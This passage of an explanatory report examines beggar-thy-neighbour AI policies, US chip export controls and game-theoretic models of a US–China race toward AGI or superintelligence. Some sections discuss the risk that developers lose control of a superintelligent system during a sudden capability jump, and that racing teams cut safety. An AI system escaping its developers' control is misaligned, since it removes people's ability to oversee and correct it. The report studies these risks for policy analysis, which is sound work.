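# Great-power rivalry, beggar-thy-neighbour AI policies and the weakening of multilateral AI governance

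## What a beggar-thy-neighbour AI policy is

Many governments spend public money and write laws to gain wealth and military strength from artificial intelligence (AI). Their efforts overlap with great-power competition, the rivalry for power and influence among the strongest states, today mainly the United States and China. Much of what governments do to promote AI leaves other countries no worse off, but some of it works by holding other countries back. Economists call measures of this kind beggar-thy-neighbour policies, meaning that one country's gain comes from other countries' losses.

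A government that wants to build up AI usually begins with a national AI strategy, a published plan for developing, using and regulating the technology. Susan Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, reports that the research hub she directs found such plans in forty-three of the sixty-eight countries it sampled, and in the European Union. China published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in 2017. The funding that follows these plans varies widely. Britain announced £100 million for AI research in February 2024, and a month later Saudi Arabia announced that it would invest $40 billion from its sovereign wealth fund in AI developers at home and abroad.

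Multilateral AI governance means the rules, standards and institutions for AI that many states adopt together. Examples in Aaronson's article include a code of conduct that the United States drew up with its G7 partners, a declaration on military uses of AI that some fifty countries endorsed, and a resolution that the UN General Assembly passed unanimously. None of these binds a state as a treaty would, so they depend heavily on goodwill. Aaronson worries that governments that discriminate against each other's AI industries will trust each other less over time.

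### Robinson's card game and the 1930s

Adam Smith complained in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that trade doctrine had taught nations "that their interest consisted in beggaring all their neighbours". Joan Robinson gave the idea its modern form in *Beggar-My-Neighbour Remedies for Unemployment* (1937), whose title borrows the name of a children's card game.

Robinson starts from two ways in which a country in a slump can create jobs. It can invest at home, which raises employment for the world as a whole. Or it can improve its trade balance by exporting more and importing less. But one country's exports are another's imports, so its trade balance can improve only if the balances of other countries worsen. The jobs it gains therefore replace jobs elsewhere, and world employment is at best unchanged. Robinson expected it to fall, because countries that lost trade would tend to raise interest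 rates, while cautious central banks in the countries that gained would be slower to lower theirs. Credit would become more expensive, which would depress activity everywhere.

She listed four ways to play the game: devaluing the currency, cutting wages, subsidising exports, and restricting imports with tariffs or quotas. A government could respond to any of these with any other. She argued that if a country stayed out, the other players would push unemployment onto it, and after a round or two this would become intolerable and its public would demand retaliation. Each government's move makes sense given what the others are doing, but all of them end up poorer, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

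The record of the 1930s mostly supports her. In June 1930 the United States raised its import duties with the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act. Using quarterly data for ninety-nine countries, *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2022) found that American exports to the countries that retaliated fell by 28 to 32 per cent. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the three economists describe the effect on America's own gains from trade as "very small and mixed". They also accept that falling output, more than tariffs, explains the collapse of world trade in those years.

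From 1931, many countries devalued their currencies by leaving the gold standard, which had fixed the value of currencies in gold. This made their exports cheaper. France and other countries that stayed on gold responded with quotas and tariffs aimed at those that had left. *Currency devaluations and beggar-my-neighbour penalties* (Albers 2019) estimates that this retaliation cut imports from the devaluing countries by 16 to 22 per cent. The devaluing countries still recovered faster from the Depression, so retaliation offset only part of their gain.

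Albers, drawing on earlier work by the economists Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs, notes that devaluation did not have to hurt the neighbours either. If gold had flowed out of the devaluing countries, it would have eased credit in the countries still on the gold standard, perhaps by enough to make up for their lost sales. But the devaluing countries on average accumulated gold. Whether devaluation hurt other countries depended on how governments carried it out, and the same is true of several AI policies.

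Governments tried to stop the spiral by agreement at a conference in London from 12 June to 27 July 1933, which was meant to stabilise currencies, lower tariffs and deal with war debts (Peterson 2022, *London Economic Conference*). According to the encyclopedia article *World Economic Conference*, the European governments, especially France, wanted to fix currencies first, while the United States pressed for tariff cuts. On 3 July, President Roosevelt dismissed the currency plan as a "purely artificial and temporary experiment" (Roosevelt 1933, *Wireless to the London Conference*). He argued that a nation's sound internal economy mattered more to its well-being than the price of its currency, and that a stable dollar at home would serve other nations better too. The conference adjourned without a major agreement. Peterson links nationalistic policies to that failure, but the tariffs and quotas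 were already in place when the delegates arrived, and they are at least as likely to have caused the failure as to have resulted from it.

### Rodrik's stricter test

The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik (2024) proposes calling a policy beggar-thy-neighbour only when the home economy's benefit depends on the harm done to other countries. One way to apply this definition is to ask whether the home economy would still gain if the policy did no harm abroad. A broader definition that counted every foreign loss would cover nearly every policy, because almost any large country's economic policy hurts somebody abroad.

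Rodrik compares two Chinese policies. When China subsidises research and development, its high-tech products become better and cheaper, and American firms that sell the same products lose. But China would gain from better technology even if no American firm competed with it, so the subsidy is not beggar-thy-neighbour. If China banned exports of a mineral for which it is the world's main supplier, world prices would rise, and Chinese manufacturers could buy the mineral more cheaply than their foreign competitors. This policy is beggar-thy-neighbour because China gains only by putting foreign firms at a disadvantage, and the gain would vanish if they could find the mineral elsewhere.

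By this standard, Rodrik concludes that most of the industrial policy of both China and the United States is not beggar-thy-neighbour. He argues that when subsidies are wasteful, domestic taxpayers and consumers bear most of the cost.

Others would use a different test from Rodrik's. *Beggar-Thy-Neighbor vs. Protectionism as Frameworks for the Trading System* (2024), a reply to Rodrik on a trade-law blog, agrees that cross-border harm is too broad a basis for rules but weighs protectionism as the alternative. The two tests can give different results, because a rule can favour domestic firms over foreign ones without benefiting from foreign losses. According to Aaronson, the economist Michael Pettis takes a broader view than Rodrik, holding that domestic policies that raise a nation's competitiveness in sectors such as AI have a beggar-thy-neighbour effect in themselves. That definition would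 cover many policies that Rodrik's test allows. Governments could plausibly agree to give up the policies that fail Rodrik's test, but he concedes that no country is likely to admit that its own policies fail it.

### What states can hoard or deny

To apply the test to AI, it helps to know what an AI industry needs from outside. There are five main inputs.

- **Chips.** Developers train and run AI on advanced chips, mostly in large data centres. The computing power these supply goes by the name of compute. A state can restrict it with an export control, a legal limit on selling a technology to named countries, firms or uses.
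- **Data.** Models learn from large collections of text, images and records. A state can require firms to store data at home, or forbid its sale to particular countries.
- **Capital.** Training is expensive, and a state can bar its investors from funding a rival's AI companies.
- **Talent.** Skilled people carry knowledge that no document holds. When the US Treasury restricted American investment in Chinese AI in October 2024, it also cited the managerial help and access to talent networks that come with the money.
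- **Models.** A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer, or the developer's government, can refuse access to foreigners, unless the developer has already released the model for anyone to download.

A chip can be used in only one data centre at a time, so when chips are scarce, each one that a foreign buyer can't get is available to someone at home. Data and trained models, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost without losing the original. A country that withholds a data set therefore has no more data than before, and its only possible gain is a weaker competitor.

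### Three kinds of AI policy

*Ordinary investment with side effects* is the largest category. The European Union is funding AI factories, centres where start-ups and researchers can train large models on public supercomputers. According to Aaronson, only European entities may use them. A developer in Brazil or Canada may lose business to a subsidised European one. But European start-ups would benefit from the computing time even if no foreign firm lost a customer, so the policy passes Rodrik's test. It might still fail a test of protectionism, since it excludes foreigners. Aaronson concludes that governments did not design such schemes to distort trade, but that the schemes may do so if they shut out foreign firms.

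*Denial of technology on security grounds* is harder to classify. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, which left China with few options for buying such chips abroad (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025). The policy works only if China goes without them, so on a loose reading of the test it is beggar-thy-neighbour. But Rodrik's wording refers to benefits to the domestic *economy*, and he explicitly allows export restrictions for national security, ideally aimed narrowly at that goal and not at punishing another country.

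Whether the denial counts as beggar-thy-neighbour then depends on its purpose. In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Girishankar and Borman defend the controls on security grounds, because China's declared policy of civil-military fusion channels commercial breakthroughs quickly into weapons. But in the same passage they also count China's strength as an "innovation competitor" among the threats to American technological leadership. Weakening a competitor to protect a commercial lead fails Rodrik's test. The scope of the controls offers some evidence about their purpose. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that controls which officials first presented as covering a few critical technologies have gradually spread over large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries. Wider controls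 are harder to justify as narrow security measures, although they could also reflect how difficult it is to separate military from civilian computing.

A deeper problem with applying an economist's test to great powers is that a government may value its lead over a rival for its own sake. Any damage to the rival then counts as a gain, and every act of denial becomes beggar-thy-neighbour by definition. The test is informative only when the benefit is something other than the lead, such as income or protection from a particular weapon.

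Rodrik's mineral ban is the clearest example of a *true beggar-thy-neighbour measure*, and it can also be an AI policy, because chipmakers depend on some of the minerals involved. Suppose the dominant supplier cuts off exports so that foreign manufacturers pay more and its own pay less. The ban produces no new technology and makes nobody safer, but it makes the world's supply of chips more expensive. A chip-exporting country that held back sales to give its own AI companies cheaper computing would be doing the same thing one step further along the supply chain. If either government claimed to be acting for national security, an outsider would have to judge that claim by which buyers the measure cuts off and whether it spares those who pose no threat.

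### Aaronson and AI nationalism

Aaronson's article in the *Journal of World Trade* is the fullest attempt to apply the 1930s concept to AI. Many governments and scholars speak of "AI sovereignty", a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. Aaronson prefers "AI nationalism" because the policies serve the nation first. In this report, AI nationalism means policies that build up a nation's own AI and may discriminate against foreign competitors. According to Aaronson, it took hold in the United States, and then among American allies, after China made AI a top national priority in 2015.

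She asks what nations are doing to build AI capacity, whether some of it distorts trade, whether some nations have adopted beggar-thy-neighbour policies, and what follows if they have. For the first question, she uses process tracing, a method that follows the steps from cause to effect within a single case. For the second, she examines data and computing infrastructure and finds a good deal of unintended distortion. Privacy laws that limit data transfers abroad, for example, can work as intended and still put foreign developers at a disadvantage.

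Her third answer is almost entirely about the United States. She finds that it has gone further than any other country in denying a competitor the chips, data and capital needed for AI. She cannot think of another case in which one country withheld so many components of a single good or service. She also points out that the United States did not deny the same inputs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are also authoritarian. This weakens the argument that the controls are meant to keep AI from authoritarian governments. It weakens the military argument less, since neither state is a military rival of the United States.

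Aaronson concludes that AI nationalist policies appear to help the countries that already have the largest and most established technology firms. Few other countries can afford the spending, and she notes that the US Federal Trade Commission counted only about twenty firms with the infrastructure, money and data to develop large language models. Countries outside that group become dependent on those inside it, a risk that the Dutch government and advisers to the Australian government have raised. She considers the effect on innovation unsettled. Studies of competition from Chinese imports found more innovation in Europe and less in the United States, and a World Bank study found that American export restrictions reduced innovation in both the United States and China.

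Aaronson calls her cases "selective, descriptive and incomplete" and stresses that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies. Those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI, so her main conclusion is difficult to test. The leading firms might have kept their position without help from nationalist policy, and she has no comparison group to show whether they would have.

Her definition of beggar-thy-neighbour is also looser than Rodrik's, although she cites him. She requires only that one country benefit at another's expense, and even then says only that "one might argue" the label fits American policy. Under Rodrik's stricter definition, she would have to show that the United States gained from China's loss. But she reports that export controls often damage the country that imposes them, including American firms for which China is a key market. In a newspaper column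 on economic nationalism, Rodrik similarly predicts that if the United States tries to undermine its rivals' technological development, it will do the rest of the world much harm and itself little good. A policy with that result would leave both sides poorer, and only a security benefit could justify it.

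## Why states race when all would gain from restraint

A government may accept a policy that makes both sides poorer if it expects the policy to keep its own country safe. But measures that reassure one state often frighten its rival, and once the rival has responded, neither may be any safer. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) contrasts this with personal safety. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain, however, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

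This is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. The dilemma arises because no authority above states can enforce their promises. Two governments that want only to keep what they have can therefore end up in an arms race or at war.

According to Jervis, the dilemma is worse when leaders fail to notice it. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that no nation had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. On that reasoning, any country that objected must be planning aggression. A British army memorandum of 1903 contains a different mistake. It compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and favoured building, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

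AI makes the dilemma harder to escape because the same tools can strengthen a country's own cyber defences or break through a rival's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise. Two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. A cautious planner will then tend to assume the worst, which feeds race dynamics, where each side speeds up or drops safeguards because it expects the other to.

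### A game for two states

A small game shows when fear of this kind leads to a race and when it need not. Two governments each decide, once and at the same time, whether to race or hold back. Let *b* be the gain from leading alone and *d* the loss from being left behind. Let *h* be the expected harm that each racer adds to both countries, meaning the probability of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. One government's payoffs are then:

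| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −*d* − *h* |
| **Race** | *b* − *h* | −2*h* |

When its rival holds back, a state is better off racing if *b* is greater than *h*, and when its rival races, it is better off racing if *d* is greater than *h*. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the logic, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| *b*, *d*, *h* | Racing alone | Left behind | Both race | Type of game |
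|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 2 | 2 | −7 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4, 5, 4.5 | −0.5 | −9.5 | −9 | Stag hunt |
| 4, 5, 6 | −2 | −11 | −12 | Restraint dominates |
| 5, 4, 4.5 | 0.5 | −8.5 | −9 | Chicken |

When *h* is 2, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get −4, although both would have got 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as was the tariff retaliation of the 1930s.

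When *h* rises to 4.5, a government that expects its rival to hold back prefers to do the same, because racing alone would leave it 0.5 worse off. If it expects the rival to race, it still races, since −9 is slightly better than −9.5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers stag, but one who doubts the others will chase the rabbit. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither government can do better by changing only its own choice.

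When *h* is 6, a government does worse by racing even if its rival is already racing. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither side needs to trust the other.

The game becomes Chicken when leading is worth more than avoiding last place. With *b* at 5, *d* at 4 and *h* at 4.5, each government wants to race alone but would rather give way if its rival is certain to race. Each therefore tries to convince the other that it will not back down. Jervis lists the usual tactics, which include making binding commitments, building a reputation for irrationality and pretending not to understand the situation. In AI, a government could publicly commit money that it cannot take back.

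In the stag hunt, a government should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above (*d* − *h*)/(*d* − *b*). This threshold is 50 per cent with the numbers in the table, and rises to 90 per cent if *d* increases from 5 to 9 and nothing else changes. A greater fear of being left behind can therefore make cooperation very hard to reach, even though it does not turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

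This fits Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma. In the American debate over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about *d*. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

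### Cutting safety to win

Governments and companies can also stay in the race and choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice with *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

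A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. How much skill matters compared with risk-taking is measured by μ. When μ is large, the teams' abilities differ so much that cutting corners rarely changes the winner.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. But it also makes disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which lowers that payoff by ε/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*).

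Armstrong and colleagues solve two further cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows the capabilities of all teams. In the table, *x* is the team's own capability, Δ is the leader's margin over the team in second place, and *K* stands for *en* − *e* + 1. Where a formula gives a safety level above 1, the level is 1.

| Teams know | Winner's safety level | Overall chance of disaster |
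|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| Only their own | *x*/*K* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*) if μ < *K*; otherwise *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everybody's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only their own | Everybody's |
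|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams raises the danger, and adding more teams usually does too. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities, because this gives them reasons to take risks that they would otherwise lack. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front.

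However, extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. When *e* and μ are both low, making every team's capability public can also be safer than having each team know only its own.

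These results seem to conflict with the security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues fear that uncertainty about who is ahead will make war more likely, because both sides may think they can win. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the same uncertainty makes the race safer. Both can be right, since one concerns war and the other concerns accidents, but publishing capabilities could then make war less likely and accidents more likely. The model also assumes that somebody will build the AI and that no team can stop, so it cannot show whether states would agree to stop.

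### Whether the danger outweighs the prize

In the two-state game, an agreement to hold back is stable only if *h* exceeds *b*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that *h* does exceed *b* for artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They grant the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers.

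Racing to build superintelligence risks war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The racing state could avoid that risk only if its rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to race against it. Hiding the project's data centres, energy use and staff would be very hard. And if the rival had a good chance of winning, the racing state would have no time to spare for safety.

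Another danger is that the developers lose control of the system. A state would gain a decisive military advantage only if its AI capabilities jumped too fast for other states to catch up, and such a jump would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their country, which would defeat the purpose of a race to protect democracy.

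Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Their argument shows that *b* and *h* rise together, because the power that makes superintelligence worth having also makes it dangerous, but not that *h* rises faster. They write that a "non-negligible probability" of these disasters is enough for both states to prefer restraint, but a small risk of disaster can still be worth taking if the prize is large enough.

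*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when racing alone stops being worthwhile. It assumes that nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence, and that if one side builds it, that side either wins or destroys everyone. Racing alone is then not worthwhile if the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, just as the comparison between *h* and *b* does not include *d*.

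The threshold changes if the technology will arrive even when states hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a normal and an accelerated pace. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of arriving first falls from one half to *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*) multiplied by the advantage of arriving first is greater than the shared cost of acceleration. For example, if arriving first is worth 10 more than arriving second, and the slower country still has a 30 per cent chance of arriving first, a country gains only 2 on average by accelerating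 alone. A joint slowdown is then stable if the shared cost is above 2.

In the RAND model, the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country therefore adds no danger by joining a rival that is already racing, so restraint can never be its best response, however large the cost. In the two-state game, each racer adds its own *h*, so restraint can be the best response even when the rival races. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a second project adds risks of its own or only makes the winner less certain.

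### The terms of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a pause would benefit purely self-interested states. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The paper's model has two states, each of which either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing carries no such risk but is slower.

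Four quantities decide the outcome:

- Δ is the front-runner's lead in capability.
- *W*, between 0 and 1, is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is high, a lead in capability says less about who will win.

Let *s* be the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85, and *L* the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies the odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

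*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

If the rival races, the state should pause only if

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1.

For two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9. If *W* stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing does less to improve the odds.

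A clear lead can make the leading state more careful and the laggard more reckless, so that the leader pauses while the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. With a lead of Δ = 0.2, and again *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice and a 62 per cent chance if it pauses while the laggard races. At *C* = 2 it prefers to pause. The laggard races because doing so raises its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

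The results depend on the assumption that racing carries a 15 per cent risk. If the risk were 5 per cent, two equal states would need *C* to reach about 2.9, instead of 1.6, before a joint pause became stable. The model's "moratorium" is also closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban, because a pausing state can still win and one state always does. A real moratorium would require states to agree to give up the prize, at least for a time.

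The model does provide an answer to one common objection. Roussel and colleagues quote a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In a stag hunt that may well be true, and it is a good reason not to stop alone. But the commentary, like the railway memorandum of 1903, leaves out the case in which neither side builds.

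### When leaders disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both assume that the two governments see the same risks. Suppose instead that in the two-state game, with *b* at 4 and *d* at 5, one government believes that *h* is 2 and the other that it is 4.5. The less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one would hold back if its rival did, but it knows its rival will race, so it races too. If the more worried government instead believes that *h* is 6, it holds back alone and is left behind. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough to stop a race, and may only cause that government to lose it.

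Roussel and colleagues think concern about AI risk is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which twenty-eight countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about policymakers. They argue that policymakers, having no experience of superintelligence, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also leave governments less worried about losing control of AI. A government gives up little by signing a declaration, so its signature is weak evidence of how much risk its leaders would accept to win the race.

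The gains that leaders weigh may also differ from those of their countries. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party facing an election has reasons to prefer quick results. One reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested a more personal motive, that superintelligence built quickly could save a decision-maker from dying of old age. Someone who expected this would assign a higher value to *b* than the public does.

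### When a lead does not last

The case for racing depends on a lead being valuable. If a rival can catch up within months, the gain from leading (*b*) and the harm from trailing (*d*) are both smaller. With *h* at 2, a *b* of 4 and a *d* of 5 produced a prisoner's dilemma, but lowering *b* to 1 and *d* to 1.25 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If followers could copy the leader's work cheaply enough, waiting might even be better than leading, but Abraham and colleagues leave that possibility for future work.

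It is unclear whether a lead in superintelligence would last. Rendall and colleagues report fears that such a lead could let a state find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a perfect missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and other writers who expect spies to erase any advantage. Katzke and Futerman think that spies could steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run it. They point out that the racing state funds its rival's progress if theft is possible, and that the rival has more reason to attack if it is not.

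The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* is also weaker if a lead is temporary, because the dangers it describes follow from a sudden and decisive jump in power. If progress is gradual and rivals keep pace, a state has less reason to attack, and developers have more time to learn to control their systems. But Rendall and colleagues observe that even unjustified fears of a disarming attack could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

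### When the game repeats

Game theory's standard remedy for the prisoner's dilemma is to repeat the game. If two players meet indefinitely and care enough about the future, each can cooperate on the condition that the other does too. Jervis recommends breaking one large bargain into many small ones for a similar reason, since each side can then check the other's conduct before risking much.

The threat of later retaliation may not restrain countries racing to AGI, because it weakens when they think the race is about to end. A government could answer a foreign tariff the following year, but it might have no chance to answer a rival's decisive breakthrough. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that repeatedly choose their pace until AGI arrives and ends the game. Suppose a country that accelerates alone gains 3 if AGI arrives in the current round and loses 1 if it does not. With a 10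 per cent chance of arrival, the expected gain is 0.3 and the expected loss 0.9, so restraint holds. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected gain is 1.5 and the expected loss 0.5, so restraint fails.

The example also assumes that a country earns less by accelerating alone while AGI is still some way off, which is doubtful if faster development brings better products sooner. The threat of permanent retaliation can work under a weaker assumption. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is distant enough, this threat can deter two countries from racing as long as both earn more before AGI arrives from a steady pace than from a mutual race.

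*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a gloomier result. It starts from a single round in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both would grow fastest by cooperating. The competition gets worse when Root adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of the technology.

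### When nobody can see who complies

The effect of inspection depends on which game the states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state still has a reason to race even with proof that its rival is holding back. With *b* at 4 and *h* at 2, a lone racer gains 2, so an agreement also needs a penalty of more than 2 for cheating. Inspection is still necessary because states cannot punish cheating they do not detect. In a stag hunt, reassurance alone can be enough. If a government needs to be 50 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, inspections that raise its confidence from 40 to 60 per cent lead it to hold back too.

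Katzke and Futerman therefore think that imperfect checks would be enough. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is low because they assume that mutual restraint is worth far more than any other outcome. They also describe a case in which the United States would race despite the danger. It expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will choose to build superintelligence.

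The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. The problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout a country's economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman accept that this describes AI in general, and that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They expect superintelligence to be easier to police, because developing it would take enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no economy would depend on it before it was built. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less compute.

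## Whether the United States and China are running the same race

In the models of Roussel, Abraham and their colleagues, both states compete for the same prize, a lead in AGI or superintelligence. If China wants something else, its best response to an American sprint may be different, and so may the best American policy. Governments publish plans that state their aims. These plans are partly advertising, but officials also use them to decide where to spend money.

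### What China says it wants

In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's cabinet, the State Council, called AI "a new focus of international competition". It wrote that developed countries were trying to seize the initiative and that China should build a first-mover advantage. It wanted Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies by 2025. By 2030, it wanted China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The Council gave national security as one reason for the plan and wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results. It saw other countries mainly as competitors, but also favoured open-source software and taking part in research abroad. It admitted that China lacked high-end chips, original algorithms and enough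 top researchers.

Eight years later, the emphasis had moved to using AI. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets out the Council's policy, known as AI Plus, for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its headline targets are a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030 for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The Council treats security mostly as another use for AI, in policing, disaster relief and the protection of the state. It describes AI as an "international public good", offers to help poorer countries develop it, and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, in line with the Global AI Governance Action Plan China had announced a month earlier.

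AI Plus also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and in very large computing clusters. A country would need these to build frontier models, but it would also need them to run AI for a billion people, so the clause is weak evidence about China's interest in superintelligence.

The current five-year plan, published in March 2026, is only slightly more explicit. In it, the planners write that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which reads the phrase as a sign that they have not committed to any approach. The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose AI" than to the English "AGI", which suggests a machine that matches people at everything. The planners are more definite about "embodied AI" (robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the physical world), which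 Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes is a target industry in the plan.

China's language about public goods deserves some scepticism. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants the rest of the world to adopt its norms and technical standards. This aim is also competitive, but China can pursue it without being the first to build superintelligence.

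### What the United States and Europe say they want

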